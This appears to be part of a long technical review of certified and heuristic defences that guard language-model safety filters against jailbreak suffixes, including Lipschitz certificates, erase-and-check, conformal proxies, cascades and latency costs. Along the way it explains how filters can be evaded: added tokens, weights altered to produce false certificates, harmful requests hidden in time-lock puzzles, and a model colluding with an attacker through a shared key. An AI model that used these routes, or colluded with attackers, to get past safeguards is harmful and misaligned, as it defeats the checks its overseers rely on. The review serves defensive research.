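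- There is no comparison with the undefended model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Vicuna-7B without any defence withstood 66% of attacks that put examples of harmful answers in the prompt. With random replacement, it withstood 16%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the step that repairs the altered text had reworded the requests and made the harm less obvious.

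## When a single pass can still prove something

Method A and Single-Pass Detection have no certificate because nobody has proved a limit on how far added text can move the scores they use. A developer who can prove such a limit for her filter needs only one forward pass to certify a prompt, whereas randomised smoothing needs many passes to estimate a vote share.

### From a margin to a radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a safety filter, the output that matters is the margin *g*(*x*), the harmful score minus the safe score. If *d*(*x*, *x′*) is the number of edits that turn prompt *x* into prompt *x′*, the constant *G* satisfies

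$$|g(x) - g(x')| \;\le\; G \cdot d(x, x')$$

After at most *k* edits, the margin is therefore at least *g*(*x*) − *Gk*. The filter still flags the prompt if this is above zero, so the certificate covers every whole number of edits *k* with

$$k < \frac{g(x)}{G}$$

Suppose a filter gives a prompt a harmful score of 3.1 and a safe score of 0.7, so the margin is 2.4. If one edit can change the margin by at most 0.5, four edits leave it at 0.4 or more, and the filter is certain to flag the result. Five edits could lower the margin by 2.5, to below zero, so the certified radius is four.

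The developer computes *G* from the network's weights once, before release. After that, certifying each prompt takes one forward pass, a subtraction and a division. She rarely knows the exact constant, but any upper bound on it gives a valid certificate with a smaller radius. The usual bound is the product of the layers' constants. If the first layer can at most double a change and the second can at most triple it, together they can enlarge it at most sixfold. The true figure is often much lower, because the change that the first layer enlarges most is rarely the one that the second layer enlarges most.

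### Counting character edits

This method was developed for images, which have a fixed size and can change by tiny amounts. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) adapted it to text in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For example, "cat" and "chat" are one edit apart.

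Their network reads text character by character and has a single convolutional layer, which combines each group of five or ten neighbouring characters. It adds up the results over all positions and converts the sum into a score for each class. For two classes *a* and *b*, the constant is

$$G_{a,b} = \lVert w_a - w_b \rVert \cdot \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{q} \lVert K_j \rVert\Big) \cdot M(E)$$

*M*(*E*) is the most that one edit can change the characters' embeddings. It is either the size of the largest embedding, for an insertion or deletion, or the largest distance between two embeddings, for a replacement. The sum covers the *q* positions in a group, because a changed character affects every group that contains it. The first factor measures how differently the last layer weights the two classes. Adding up the positions cannot enlarge the change, so that step adds no factor.

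Abad Rocamora and colleagues then divide each layer by its own constant during training. This keeps the total at one or less, so one edit can move the margin by at most one point.

The method was compared with two slower ones. Brute force runs the network on every text that is one edit away, up to 85,686 versions for a news article, which finds the worst-case accuracy exactly. Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take. It normally needs a single pass for images, but for text, an interval wide enough to allow any character at any position would cover every text of that length. The method therefore also has to run the first layers on each edited version, which makes it as slow as brute force.

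The table gives results for the version of the network with the highest Lipschitz-certified accuracy at one edit. The times are averages per text.

| Texts | Correct, no edits | Brute force, one edit | Interval, one edit | Lipschitz, one edit | Lipschitz, two edits | Interval time | Lipschitz time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 31.5 s | 0.0097 s |
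| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 3.0 s | 0.0022 s |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 138 s | 0.0047 s |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 990 s | 0.014 s |

On SST-2, with another version of the network, the interval method certified 33.9%, compared with 14.7% for the Lipschitz method. Neither brute force nor the interval method could handle two edits in practice. The running times that Abad Rocamora and colleagues report imply a speed-up of roughly 900 to 165,000 times, or three to five orders of magnitude, rather than the four to seven they state.

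The brute-force column shows how much certified accuracy understates true worst-case accuracy. On AG-News, the network withstood every possible single edit on 62.1% of texts, but the Lipschitz method could prove this for only 38.8%. The attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran left accuracy at 62.2%, so for one edit on this small network, the attack gave a much closer estimate of the worst case than the proof did. With two edits, the attack left accuracy at 46.5% and the proof covered 13.9% of texts. The true worst-case accuracy is somewhere between those figures, but nobody knows where.

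### What the developer gives up

The constraint reduces the network's ordinary accuracy. On a separate set of SST-2 sentences, the same network without the constraint classified 87.2% correctly, but its constant was 129 and it had no certified accuracy. With the constraint, it classified 66.6% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 7.2% at one edit. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 55.7% of the time.

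Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried penalising a large constant during training instead of fixing it at one. The strongest penalty produced a certified accuracy of 55.7%, much higher than 7.2%, because the network gave nearly every text the same answer and no edit could change it. Even without edits, the network classified only 56.2% of texts correctly.

The certificates also cover only very small changes. A suffix of 20 tokens usually contains dozens of characters, each of which counts as an insertion, so a radius of one or two edits protects against little more than typing errors. On the long Fake-News articles, certified accuracy fell to about 4% at ten edits. Short texts were harder to certify. The SST-2 sentences that the method certified at one edit averaged 127 characters, compared with 98 for the others, and most AdvBench requests are also short.

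The method is hard to extend to the filters that services use. Adding convolutional layers lowered both ordinary and certified accuracy. DistilBERT and Llama 2 are transformers, whose standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. They also read tokens instead of characters, and changing one character can alter how a whole word splits into tokens. Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that other researchers have recently applied Lipschitz certification to models with billions of parameters, so network size alone may not be the obstacle.

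Randomised smoothing works with any network, so it avoids these restrictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a version on their own networks, using 5,000 copies of each text with 90% of the characters deleted at random. On AG-News it certified 4.6% of texts at one edit, compared with 38.8% for the Lipschitz method, and took 1.68 seconds instead of about 0.01. On SST-2 it certified slightly more than the Lipschitz method. The comparison probably understates what random deletion can do, because the networks were trained on complete texts.

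### When rounding breaks the proof

The derivation of the radius assumes exact arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of nearly every operation. A network run this way has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense, because rounding can make its outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are.

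Murray looked for false certificates from a formally verified program that does its own calculations exactly. The networks he tested classified images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. He found 30 false certificates for each network, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He found no ordinary test image with a false certificate at the radii normally used to test these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3.

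The results changed when he assumed that an attacker could alter the weights. He modified each network so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger while its behaviour in exact arithmetic stayed almost the same. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 certificates (2.5%) were false for the clothing network, and at least 370 (7.9%) for the object network.

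Murray fixes this by calculating how far rounding could move the outputs for any input within the radius, and requiring a margin large enough to cover that as well. The check still takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It certifies slightly fewer images on most of his networks and noticeably fewer on the object network. Measuring the rounding errors before release recovers most of the loss on that network.

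Nobody has repeated these tests on text. The smallest change to a text is one character, so false certificates at radii near zero have no direct equivalent there. Even so, a developer who downloads a filter from an untrusted source should not rely on a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic. Erase-and-check does not have this weakness, because its proof only requires the filter to give the same verdict whenever it sees the same text.

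### Certifying only the last layer

A transformer filter turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its internal representation. The last layer then computes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it into a score between zero and one. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid the difficulty of analysing a whole transformer by certifying only this last layer.

They collected the representations of 10,000 toxic statements and drew a box around them, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each number. With weights *w* and a constant *b*, the lowest sum anywhere in the box is

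$$z_{\min} = \sum_{i} \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b$$

If the score for this sum is above the filter's threshold, the filter flags every representation in the box. The calculation is exact and takes negligible time.

Kezins and colleagues trained three filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each with one large box and with several smaller ones around clusters of similar statements. Every test failed, meaning that some point in a box scored below the threshold. They conclude that all three filters have provable safety holes.

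A box can fail even if the filter flags every statement in it. Suppose each representation has only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1, and the filter flags sums above zero. The representations (1, 0) and (3, 4) both give a sum of 2. The box around them also contains (1, 4), which gives −2, so the box fails even though there may be no statement with that representation. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes to fit the data more closely, which removes some of this empty space.

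They argue that empty space does not explain their results, because several of the 10,000 statements scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. But these low scores make it unsurprising that the large box failed. The box contains every statement used to build it, so it fails if the filter misses even one, and the developer would have found that statement by running the filter on the collection. If the filter had flagged them all, every weighted average of their representations would also have scored above the threshold, because the last layer computes a weighted sum. A certificate for the region between known statements therefore adds little to the test results on those statements.

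Kezins and colleagues also fitted normal distributions to the representations and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. The table compares this coverage with each filter's results on 100 toxic and 100 safe statements. The last column follows from their reported accuracy figures.

| Filter | Threshold | Coverage | Toxic statements flagged | Safe statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
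| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

BERT reaches full coverage only at a threshold where it also flags more than half of the safe statements. At its higher threshold, it flagged 86% of the toxic test statements, although its coverage is only 55%. Llama has a similar gap. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, so either the test statements were easier than the 10,000 or the normal distributions fit the representations badly. Coverage is also an average over a fitted distribution, and an attacker does not choose prompts at random from it.

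Neither passing nor failing the test directly proves anything about prompts. To show that a passed test protects a request *P* against added text *α*, the developer would also have to prove that the representation of *P* + *α* stays inside the box for every allowed *α*. That depends on all the earlier layers, and Kezins and colleagues say they guarantee nothing about those. They report that the large box for Llama contained only 23% of new toxic statements, even though nobody had altered those statements to evade the filter. A point that fails the test may not correspond to any text, and there is no way to convert it back into a prompt to check.

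### A limit on all cheap filters

Lipschitz certificates cover small changes to requests that the filter already catches. One might hope for a cheap filter that catches every prompt capable of producing a harmful answer, whatever its form. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that no such filter can work for every language model. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

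- The filter runs significantly faster than the model it protects.
- Its developer can send test prompts to the model during training, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when it is in use.
- Harmless prompts vary widely, and the filter has to accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, and extra processors do not shorten the work. Cryptographers believe that they exist but have not proved it.

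Under these assumptions, there is a model and a quick way to generate prompts that make it produce harmful answers, where no filter of this kind can tell those prompts from harmless ones. Each prompt looks ordinary but contains a harmful request locked in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve and the filter does not. A filter that accepts 99% of harmless prompts must also accept almost exactly 99% of these harmful ones.

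The result covers any filtering method, including those not yet invented. It also covers a small filter that runs many times in parallel, as in erase-and-check, because extra processors do not help solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues point out that real filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, since a large filter would add too much delay and cost. They conclude that a filter outside the model cannot be reliable if it uses far less computation than the model.

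The certificate of erase-and-check applies only to requests that the filter flags in plain form. The prompts in the theorem contain no plain request for the filter to recognise, so they fall outside the threat model, and the theorem does not contradict the certificate.

The theorem establishes that at least one model open to this kind of attack could exist, but it doesn't show that any existing model is. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, an earlier version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such a model's behaviour may be contrived. They still consider the result a warning, because weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks. For a developer choosing a filter that uses little compute, the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all prompts and all models, but it doesn't indicate how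 many ordinary attacks the filter will miss.

The theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues observe that a developer with such a filter would have to make sure it was safe too, and could use it in place of the model. Even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

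Checking the answer instead of the prompt does not always remove the problem. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read the model's answers, even if they run for longer than the model. That result applies only where harm is hard to judge from the text, as with a business plan whose consequences emerge later. They agree that filtering answers is straightforward where a filter can easily recognise a harmful one.

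The theorem on prompts also does not cover defences that read the model's internal values while it processes the prompt, as one version of Single-Pass Detection does. Such a defence can use what the model has computed so far, including the solution to any puzzle the model has solved. Ball and colleagues take their results as a reason to give auditors access to model weights, but they do not prove that a filter with that access would succeed.

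## Calibrated stand-ins and two-stage defences

A Lipschitz certificate takes one forward pass because the developer has already proved how fast the filter's score can change. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) introduces ProxC (short for proxy certificate), which certifies with a single pass without such a proof, but its guarantee holds only on average. Before release, ProxC runs randomised smoothing on a few hundred inputs and uses the results to set the threshold for a check that needs much less computation. After release, this check determines which of the model's answers are approved.

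### How ProxC works

The full certificate approves an answer if it proves that no allowed attack can change it. ProxC tries to imitate these decisions. It makes a false approval if it approves an answer that an attack has changed. The developer chooses the highest rate of false approvals she will accept, such as 5% of all inputs, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect 200 to 500 clean inputs of the kind that the service will receive. They don't need labels.
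2. Run the full certificate on each one, using 2,000 noisy copies, and note which answers it does not approve.
3. Make one more noisy copy of each input and record the model's score for its answer.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that few enough of the unapproved inputs exceed.
5. After release, make one noisy copy of each new input, and approve the answer if the score is above the threshold.

Step 4 counts only the inputs that the full certificate did not approve. If the certificate approved a clean input, no allowed attack can change the answer, so ProxC does no harm by approving an attacked version of that input.

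An attack may also raise the score, so the developer has to aim for a lower rate on clean inputs than the one she will accept under attack. For images with normally distributed noise of standard deviation *σ* and attacks of size up to *r*, the smoothing bound turns an accepted rate *α* into the stricter target

$$\alpha_r = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma\big)$$

With *α* = 5%, *r* = 0.14 and *σ* = 0.5, the target is 2.7%.

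### Conformal risk control

The rule for choosing the threshold comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It applies to any loss between 0 and some maximum *B* that never rises as the threshold *λ* rises. If *R̂*(*λ*) is the average loss on *n* calibration inputs, the rule is

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \tfrac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \tfrac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\}$$

The developer adds one imaginary input with the worst possible loss to stand for the next real input, whose loss she does not know yet. She then picks the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all *n* + 1 inputs is at most *α*. This keeps the expected loss on the next real input at or below *α*.

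In ProxC, an input has a loss of 1 if ProxC approves it and the full certificate does not, and 0 otherwise. Calibration adds one imaginary input with a loss of 1. With 500 real calibration inputs and a target of 2.7%, at most 12 of them may have a loss of 1, because 13/501 is below the target and 14/501 is above it. If the full certificate approves 70% of the real inputs, it leaves about 150 unapproved, and the threshold has to exclude all but 12 of those. With fewer than 36 real inputs, the imaginary input's loss alone puts the average above the target, so ProxC approves nothing.

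The rule also requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this.

The condition that the loss never rises as the threshold increases matters just as much. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without it, the expected loss can exceed the target by almost any amount up to the maximum. ProxC meets the condition because a higher threshold can only withdraw approvals. A loss that combined missed attacks and false alarms would not meet it, because a stricter filter misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms.

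*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but helps little unless the original loss hardly ever rose as the threshold got stricter. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proves guarantees for other losses, provided that the tuning procedure stays close to a reference procedure that controls the risk on the full data.

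### Pointwise and marginal guarantees

A pointwise guarantee holds for each individual input. A marginal guarantee holds only on average over inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 inputs are in one uncommon language. A defence that wrongly approves all 50 and none of the other 950 has an average error of 5%, so it satisfies a marginal limit of 5% while giving speakers of that language no protection. Randomised smoothing that limits the chance of error to 5% for every input could not fail in this way. On average, it would issue at most 2.5 false certificates for the 50.

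Zargarbashi and colleagues measured how much ProxC's errors vary between classes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With attacks of size 0.12, the false-approval rate ranged from 2.1% for dogs to 3.5% for trucks. The differences were larger among the answers ProxC approved. The full certificate did not support 12.4% of the approvals for deer, compared with 3.8% for ships. A separate threshold for each class would even out the errors, but the developer would need more calibration inputs and have to know the classes in advance.

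The average is also taken over calibration sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, so a developer who calibrates once may get an unlucky set. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the target rate on clean inputs was 2.97%. Over 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each, the actual rate averaged 2.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. If the rates were roughly normally distributed, about two in five sets produced a rate above the target. With 5,000 images per set, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 points.

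### Savings and losses on images

The main test used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with attacks of size 0.14 and an accepted false-approval rate of 5%.

| Method | Answers approved | False approvals | Passes to certify | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomised smoothing | 70.06% | not applicable | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC, then full smoothing if ProxC does not approve | 72.35% | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

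ProxC reduces certification from 1,950 passes to one, but the total falls only from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39. The other 50 passes determine the answer by majority vote over noisy copies. A safety filter would still need them, because they decide whether it classifies the prompt as harmful or safe.

A variant called ProxC-A uses the same noisy copy for the answer and the approval, so it needs only one pass. Its guarantee applies to a random answer, which may differ the next time someone sends the same input. On CIFAR-10 images under attacks of size 0.12, ProxC-A approved 39.5% of answers, compared with 44.9% for ProxC.

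The loss grows with the size of the attack. At an attack size of 0.5, full smoothing approved 54.65% of ImageNet answers and ProxC approved 29.01%. At 0.75, full smoothing approved 45.54% and ProxC approved none. This is because the formula for the stricter target gives about 0.08% at 0.75, which requires about 1,200 calibration inputs, and Zargarbashi and colleagues used at most 500.

More computation before release recovers part of the loss. A third variant, ProxC-H, runs 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input to estimate the false-approval rate under attack more accurately. With a larger image model and attacks of size 0.5, this raised the approved share from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for full smoothing. Calibrating on 400 inputs takes eight million passes, but the developer needs to do this only once.

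### Results on text

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a text classifier that sorts AG-News articles into four topics. The smoothing deletes random tokens instead of adding noise. If it deletes each token with probability *p* and the attacker inserts *r* tokens, the stricter target is *α* times *p*ʳ. For example, with *p* = 0.9 and three inserted tokens, a developer who accepts an *α* of 5% has to aim for 3.6%.

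With three tokens, the full certificate approved 61.8% of answers, while ProxC approved only 23.9% even though it guaranteed less. The full certificate covers any three insertions, deletions or replacements, but ProxC's guarantee covers only three insertions.

A full certificate for insertions alone would approve more answers, because with 90% deletion and a majority vote it would require a vote share above 0.64 instead of 0.77. ProxC might also improve if the developer calibrated it against that certificate, since fewer of its approvals would count as false, but nobody has published that comparison.

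The false-approval rate looks small partly because it is a share of all inputs. Someone relying on an approved answer needs to know what share of approvals are false. The table uses the published figures to calculate both rates, along with the share of answers not approved by the full certificate that were approved by ProxC.

| Test | Approved by ProxC | False approvals, share of all inputs | Share of ProxC's approvals | Share of answers the full certificate did not approve |
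|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, size 0.14 | 56.11% | 2.29% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| AG-News, 1 inserted token | 70.7% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 42% |
| AG-News, 3 inserted tokens | 23.9% | 3.7% | 15% | 9.7% |
| AG-News, 5 inserted tokens | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% | 3.9% |

With five inserted tokens, ProxC meets its 5% limit even though the full certificate supports only about a quarter of its approvals. The full certificate is conservative, so some of the other approved answers may still be impossible to change. But ProxC's reported certified accuracy counts the unsupported approvals whenever the model's label was correct, so it is not a certified accuracy in the usual sense.

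Zargarbashi and colleagues chose to limit errors as a share of all inputs because the share of vulnerable inputs is hard to estimate when few inputs are vulnerable. A developer who wants to limit errors among approvals has to choose a lower *α*, which further reduces the number of approvals.

### Why jailbreak attempts do not fit

ProxC lets the attacker make any allowed change to an input, even with full knowledge of the model, but it assumes that the clean input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. This is reasonable if the attacker tampers with other people's inputs. It may not hold when someone wants a harmful answer from a chat model, because that person writes the clean request as well as the added tokens.

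If the developer calibrates on ordinary traffic, harmful requests may be too rare to affect the average much. If they make up 1% of prompts, for example, ProxC could approve a false "safe" verdict on every one of them and still be well below a 5% limit.

Calibrating only on harmful requests removes that problem, but the guarantee then covers requests drawn at random from the developer's collection, and an attacker can look for the exceptions. If ProxC always fails on 5% of requests, an attacker who tries ten random ones has about a 40% chance of finding a failure. Once the attacker publishes it, others can send the same request, and the average failure rate over the collection no longer describes the traffic the developer receives.

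Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the false-approval rate can exceed *α* in parts of the distribution, and that the attacker must not control it. They suggest running the full certificate on a few recent inputs and recalibrating when traffic changes. A chat service could not easily do this, because calibration requires clean prompts and attackers may already have altered some of the recent ones.

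They consider ProxC suitable for auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness, high-throughput content pipelines, and services where the fast check decides whether to run the slower certificate. In all of these uses, a small rate of false approvals has to be acceptable. ProxC is a doubtful choice for a content pipeline if the people submitting material are trying to get prohibited material through.

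### Early rejection and early acceptance

In a two-stage defence, a fast check runs first, and the full certified defence runs only on the inputs that the check forwards. The effect on the guarantee depends on which decisions are based on the fast check alone.

If the cheap check may only reject prompts, the detection guarantee still holds, because every prompt that the full defence would have rejected is still rejected by one stage or the other. However, the cheap check may add false alarms. It also saves little computation when most prompts are safe, because safe prompts still have to go through the full defence. If 1% of prompts are harmful, rejecting all of them early saves at most 1% of the second stage's computation.

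Accepting safe prompts early can save much more time, but an attacker who fools the first check bypasses the full defence. If the DistilBERT filter could accept prompts before erase-and-check examined them, detection of Kumar and colleagues' attacked prompts would fall from 100% to zero. Using GreedyEC as the filter would work much better against the attacks tried so far, but the guaranteed minimum detection rate for suffixes of two or more tokens would still be zero.

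Early acceptance therefore preserves the guarantee only if the first stage is itself proven not to accept an attacked version of a harmful request. For attacks that add tokens, the first stage can accept a prompt only after proving that it would still label the prompt safe after every allowed deletion. One of those deletions restores the plain request, so the first stage can accept an attacked prompt only if it would also label the plain request safe. The guarantee then covers harmful requests that the first stage flags in plain form and the full defence is certain to catch. If the first stage flags 92 of 100 plain harmful requests and the full defence is certain to catch all 100, the combination is guaranteed to catch at least 92%.

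ProxC with fallback accepts some inputs early based on a marginal guarantee, so the combination has only a marginal guarantee too. The full certificate runs only on the remaining inputs, so it cannot correct ProxC's false approvals. The combination's approved share of 72.35% is therefore the full certificate's 70.06% plus 2.29% false approvals.

### Cascades with a proof at every stage

In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) built a cascade that keeps its guarantee and used it to certify a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A fast method first computes a rough upper limit on the damage an allowed attack could do. If that limit is low enough, the cascade certifies the input. Otherwise, a slower method computes a tighter limit.

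Neither method can certify an input that an allowed attack could defeat, so the cascade can't either. On one network, the fast method certified 42% of inputs and the slow one 88%. The cascade also certified 88% and cut the average time per input from 329 to 191 minutes. In a harder test on the same network, the cascade certified 68%, two percentage points more than the slow method alone, because each method certified some inputs the other did not.

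Both stages of this cascade analyse the same network. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades of different networks, which return the answer of the first network able to certify its own. It shows that the cascade's guarantee can fail even if each network has a valid certificate.

The same thing could happen with two safety filters. Suppose the first filter misclassifies an unmodified harmful request as safe but cannot certify that verdict, and the second certifies that the request is harmful. The cascade then reports a certified "harmful" verdict. If an attacker adds tokens that let the first filter certify its "safe" verdict, the cascade accepts the prompt. Each filter's certificate is correct, but the second filter's certificate does not guarantee that the second filter will still decide the verdict after the attack.

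In Mangal and colleagues' tests on small images, one cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 97% but an accuracy under attack of 11%. A cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network. Mangal and colleagues prove that a weighted vote among the networks can have a valid certificate, but voting requires running every network, so it saves no computation.

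### The average cost of two stages

Let *c*₁ be the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one, and *a* the share of inputs that the cheap check settles. Every input incurs the first cost, and the share 1 − *a* also incurs the second, so the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + (1-a)\,c_2$$

A two-stage defence is faster on average than the slow check alone if *a*, the fraction of inputs the first stage settles, is greater than *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the times the first and second checks take per input. As the first stage, ProxC would need to settle more than one input in 1,950.

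Maleki and colleagues' times match this formula exactly if the fast method takes no time, since 58% of 328.98 minutes is 190.8. They say they left out the fast method's time because it is so small. The exact match suggests that they calculated the cascade's time from the average instead of measuring it. If the inputs that reach the slow method take longer than average, the real saving is smaller.

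For ProxC on ImageNet, the published approval share of 56.11% gives

$$1 + 0.4389 \times 1{,}950 \approx 857$$

passes for certification, but Zargarbashi and colleagues report 779. Their cost table uses the same formula with 39.9% of inputs passed on instead of 43.89%. Similar differences appear at other attack sizes, in both directions. At 0.5, for example, the cost table implies that ProxC approved 25.0% of answers, while the results table gives 29.01%. The two tables may come from different calibration sets, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. Using 857 passes and adding the 50 for the answer lowers the overall gain from 2.41 times to 2.2 times.

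Making the fast check faster would barely help. With 56% of inputs settled early, average certification time cannot fall by more than a factor of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. A tenfold speedup requires the fast check to settle at least 90% of inputs. On AG-News with three inserted tokens, ProxC settled 23.9%, which limits the speedup to a factor of 1.3. Inputs that the fast check passes on also take slightly longer than they would without it, so the two-stage defence reduces the average time but not the longest delay.

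## Choosing a defence under a latency budget

A latency budget is the maximum delay that safety checks may add to each request. Developers often set it for slow requests as well as average ones. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a filter built for production use, sets a target of finishing 90% of checks within 100 milliseconds. A developer with that limit can run full erase-and-check for some attacks on short prompts. For most other attacks, she has to give up the proof or accept a longer delay.

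### Why most services use heuristic filters

A heuristic filter performs well in tests but has no certificate. One reason to prefer it is that every user waits for a defence's checks and risks a false alarm, although very few users are attackers. Zargarbashi and colleagues call full certification especially wasteful for this reason. Kumar and colleagues themselves say that many applications may not need a certified guarantee and may be better served by a faster defence that works well in practice.

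False alarms can do visible damage. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict filters that moved flagged users to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though it later got a normal answer. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had expected the filters to affect fewer than 5% of sessions, but researchers and developers began complaining of false alarms within hours.

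A certificate for added tokens also gives no guarantee against other kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail configurations on Llama-3-8B. One of their attacks, which adapts to the defence over several turns of conversation, succeeded in more than 90% of cases against 11 of the 13 configurations, and in 91% with no guardrail. They did not test erase-and-check, but its certificate would not have covered this attack.

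Long prompts increase latency further, and a user may paste in a document of several thousand tokens. Both the number of possible inserted blocks and the time per check grow with the length of the prompt. *Persona Guardrail* explains that a filter that outputs only a verdict spends nearly all its time reading the prompt.

### The case for paying for a proof

Attackers search for the inputs that average-case tests miss. If a filter fails on one in 100,000 variations of a harmful request, most tests will not reveal it. An attacker who automatically tries 100,000 variations has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, and can then share it. A certificate rules out such failures for every variation it covers.

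Whether a certified defence is worth its extra false alarms depends on how much harm a missed request does. Suppose it stops ten more harmful requests a day than a heuristic filter but wrongly blocks 19,500 more safe ones. Ignoring the extra computation, it is worthwhile if a miss does at least 1,950 times as much harm as a false alarm. Misses are unlikely to be that harmful for a service that writes product descriptions, but they might be for one whose answers could help someone build a biological weapon.

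The number ten is the weak point in this calculation. Some attackers will reword their requests if the certificate blocks added suffixes, so the defence may prevent fewer harmful answers than the number of suffixes it catches. It still blocks an attack that is easy to automate, and Kumar and colleagues note that a single suffix can work for several requests and models. The case for a certificate is therefore strongest when a miss would have very serious consequences and other defences make the remaining attacks difficult. A service in this position can run a heuristic filter alongside erase-and-check without losing the guarantee, as long as the filter can only reject prompts.

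### What practical filters cost

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) state that existing checks add about 250 to 900 milliseconds per request. This range fits large language models acting as judges better than filters in general. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured 38 milliseconds for one small classifier and 53 for a commercial service, but up to 8.6 seconds for large models told to reason before deciding. For robots and other embodied agents, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found delays from practically zero for simple rules to 22.8 seconds per task for a method that reasons about every action.

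Several developers have published timings for their own small filters. Meta timed the two classifiers covered in *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* on an NVIDIA A100 with 512-token inputs. Ahmed and colleagues timed Reflex-Guard one prompt at a time on a Tesla T4, an older and slower processor.

| Filter | Average time per prompt | Attacks or harmful prompts detected | Safe prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
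| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 19.3 ms | 88.7% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 92.4 ms | 97.5% | 1% |
| Reflex-Guard, most accurate version | 69.8 ms | 95.9% | about 5% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the test prompts and hardware differ. Prompt Guard 2 also has a different task, which is to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. It should therefore label a plain harmful request as benign. Erase-and-check needs a filter that flags plain harmful requests, so with Prompt Guard 2 as the filter, its guarantee would cover almost none of them. Meta also warns that attackers may design prompts to get past the classifiers.

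Reflex-Guard turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning and passes them to a simple classifier. Its developers advertise 95.9% detection at 37.6 milliseconds, but the two figures belong to different versions. The time is for the fastest version and adds up its component times, leaving out overheads such as data conversion. Measured from start to finish, that version averaged 54.9 milliseconds. The most accurate version took about 464 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, but that figure rests on one or two requests, because the test had only 100 prompts.

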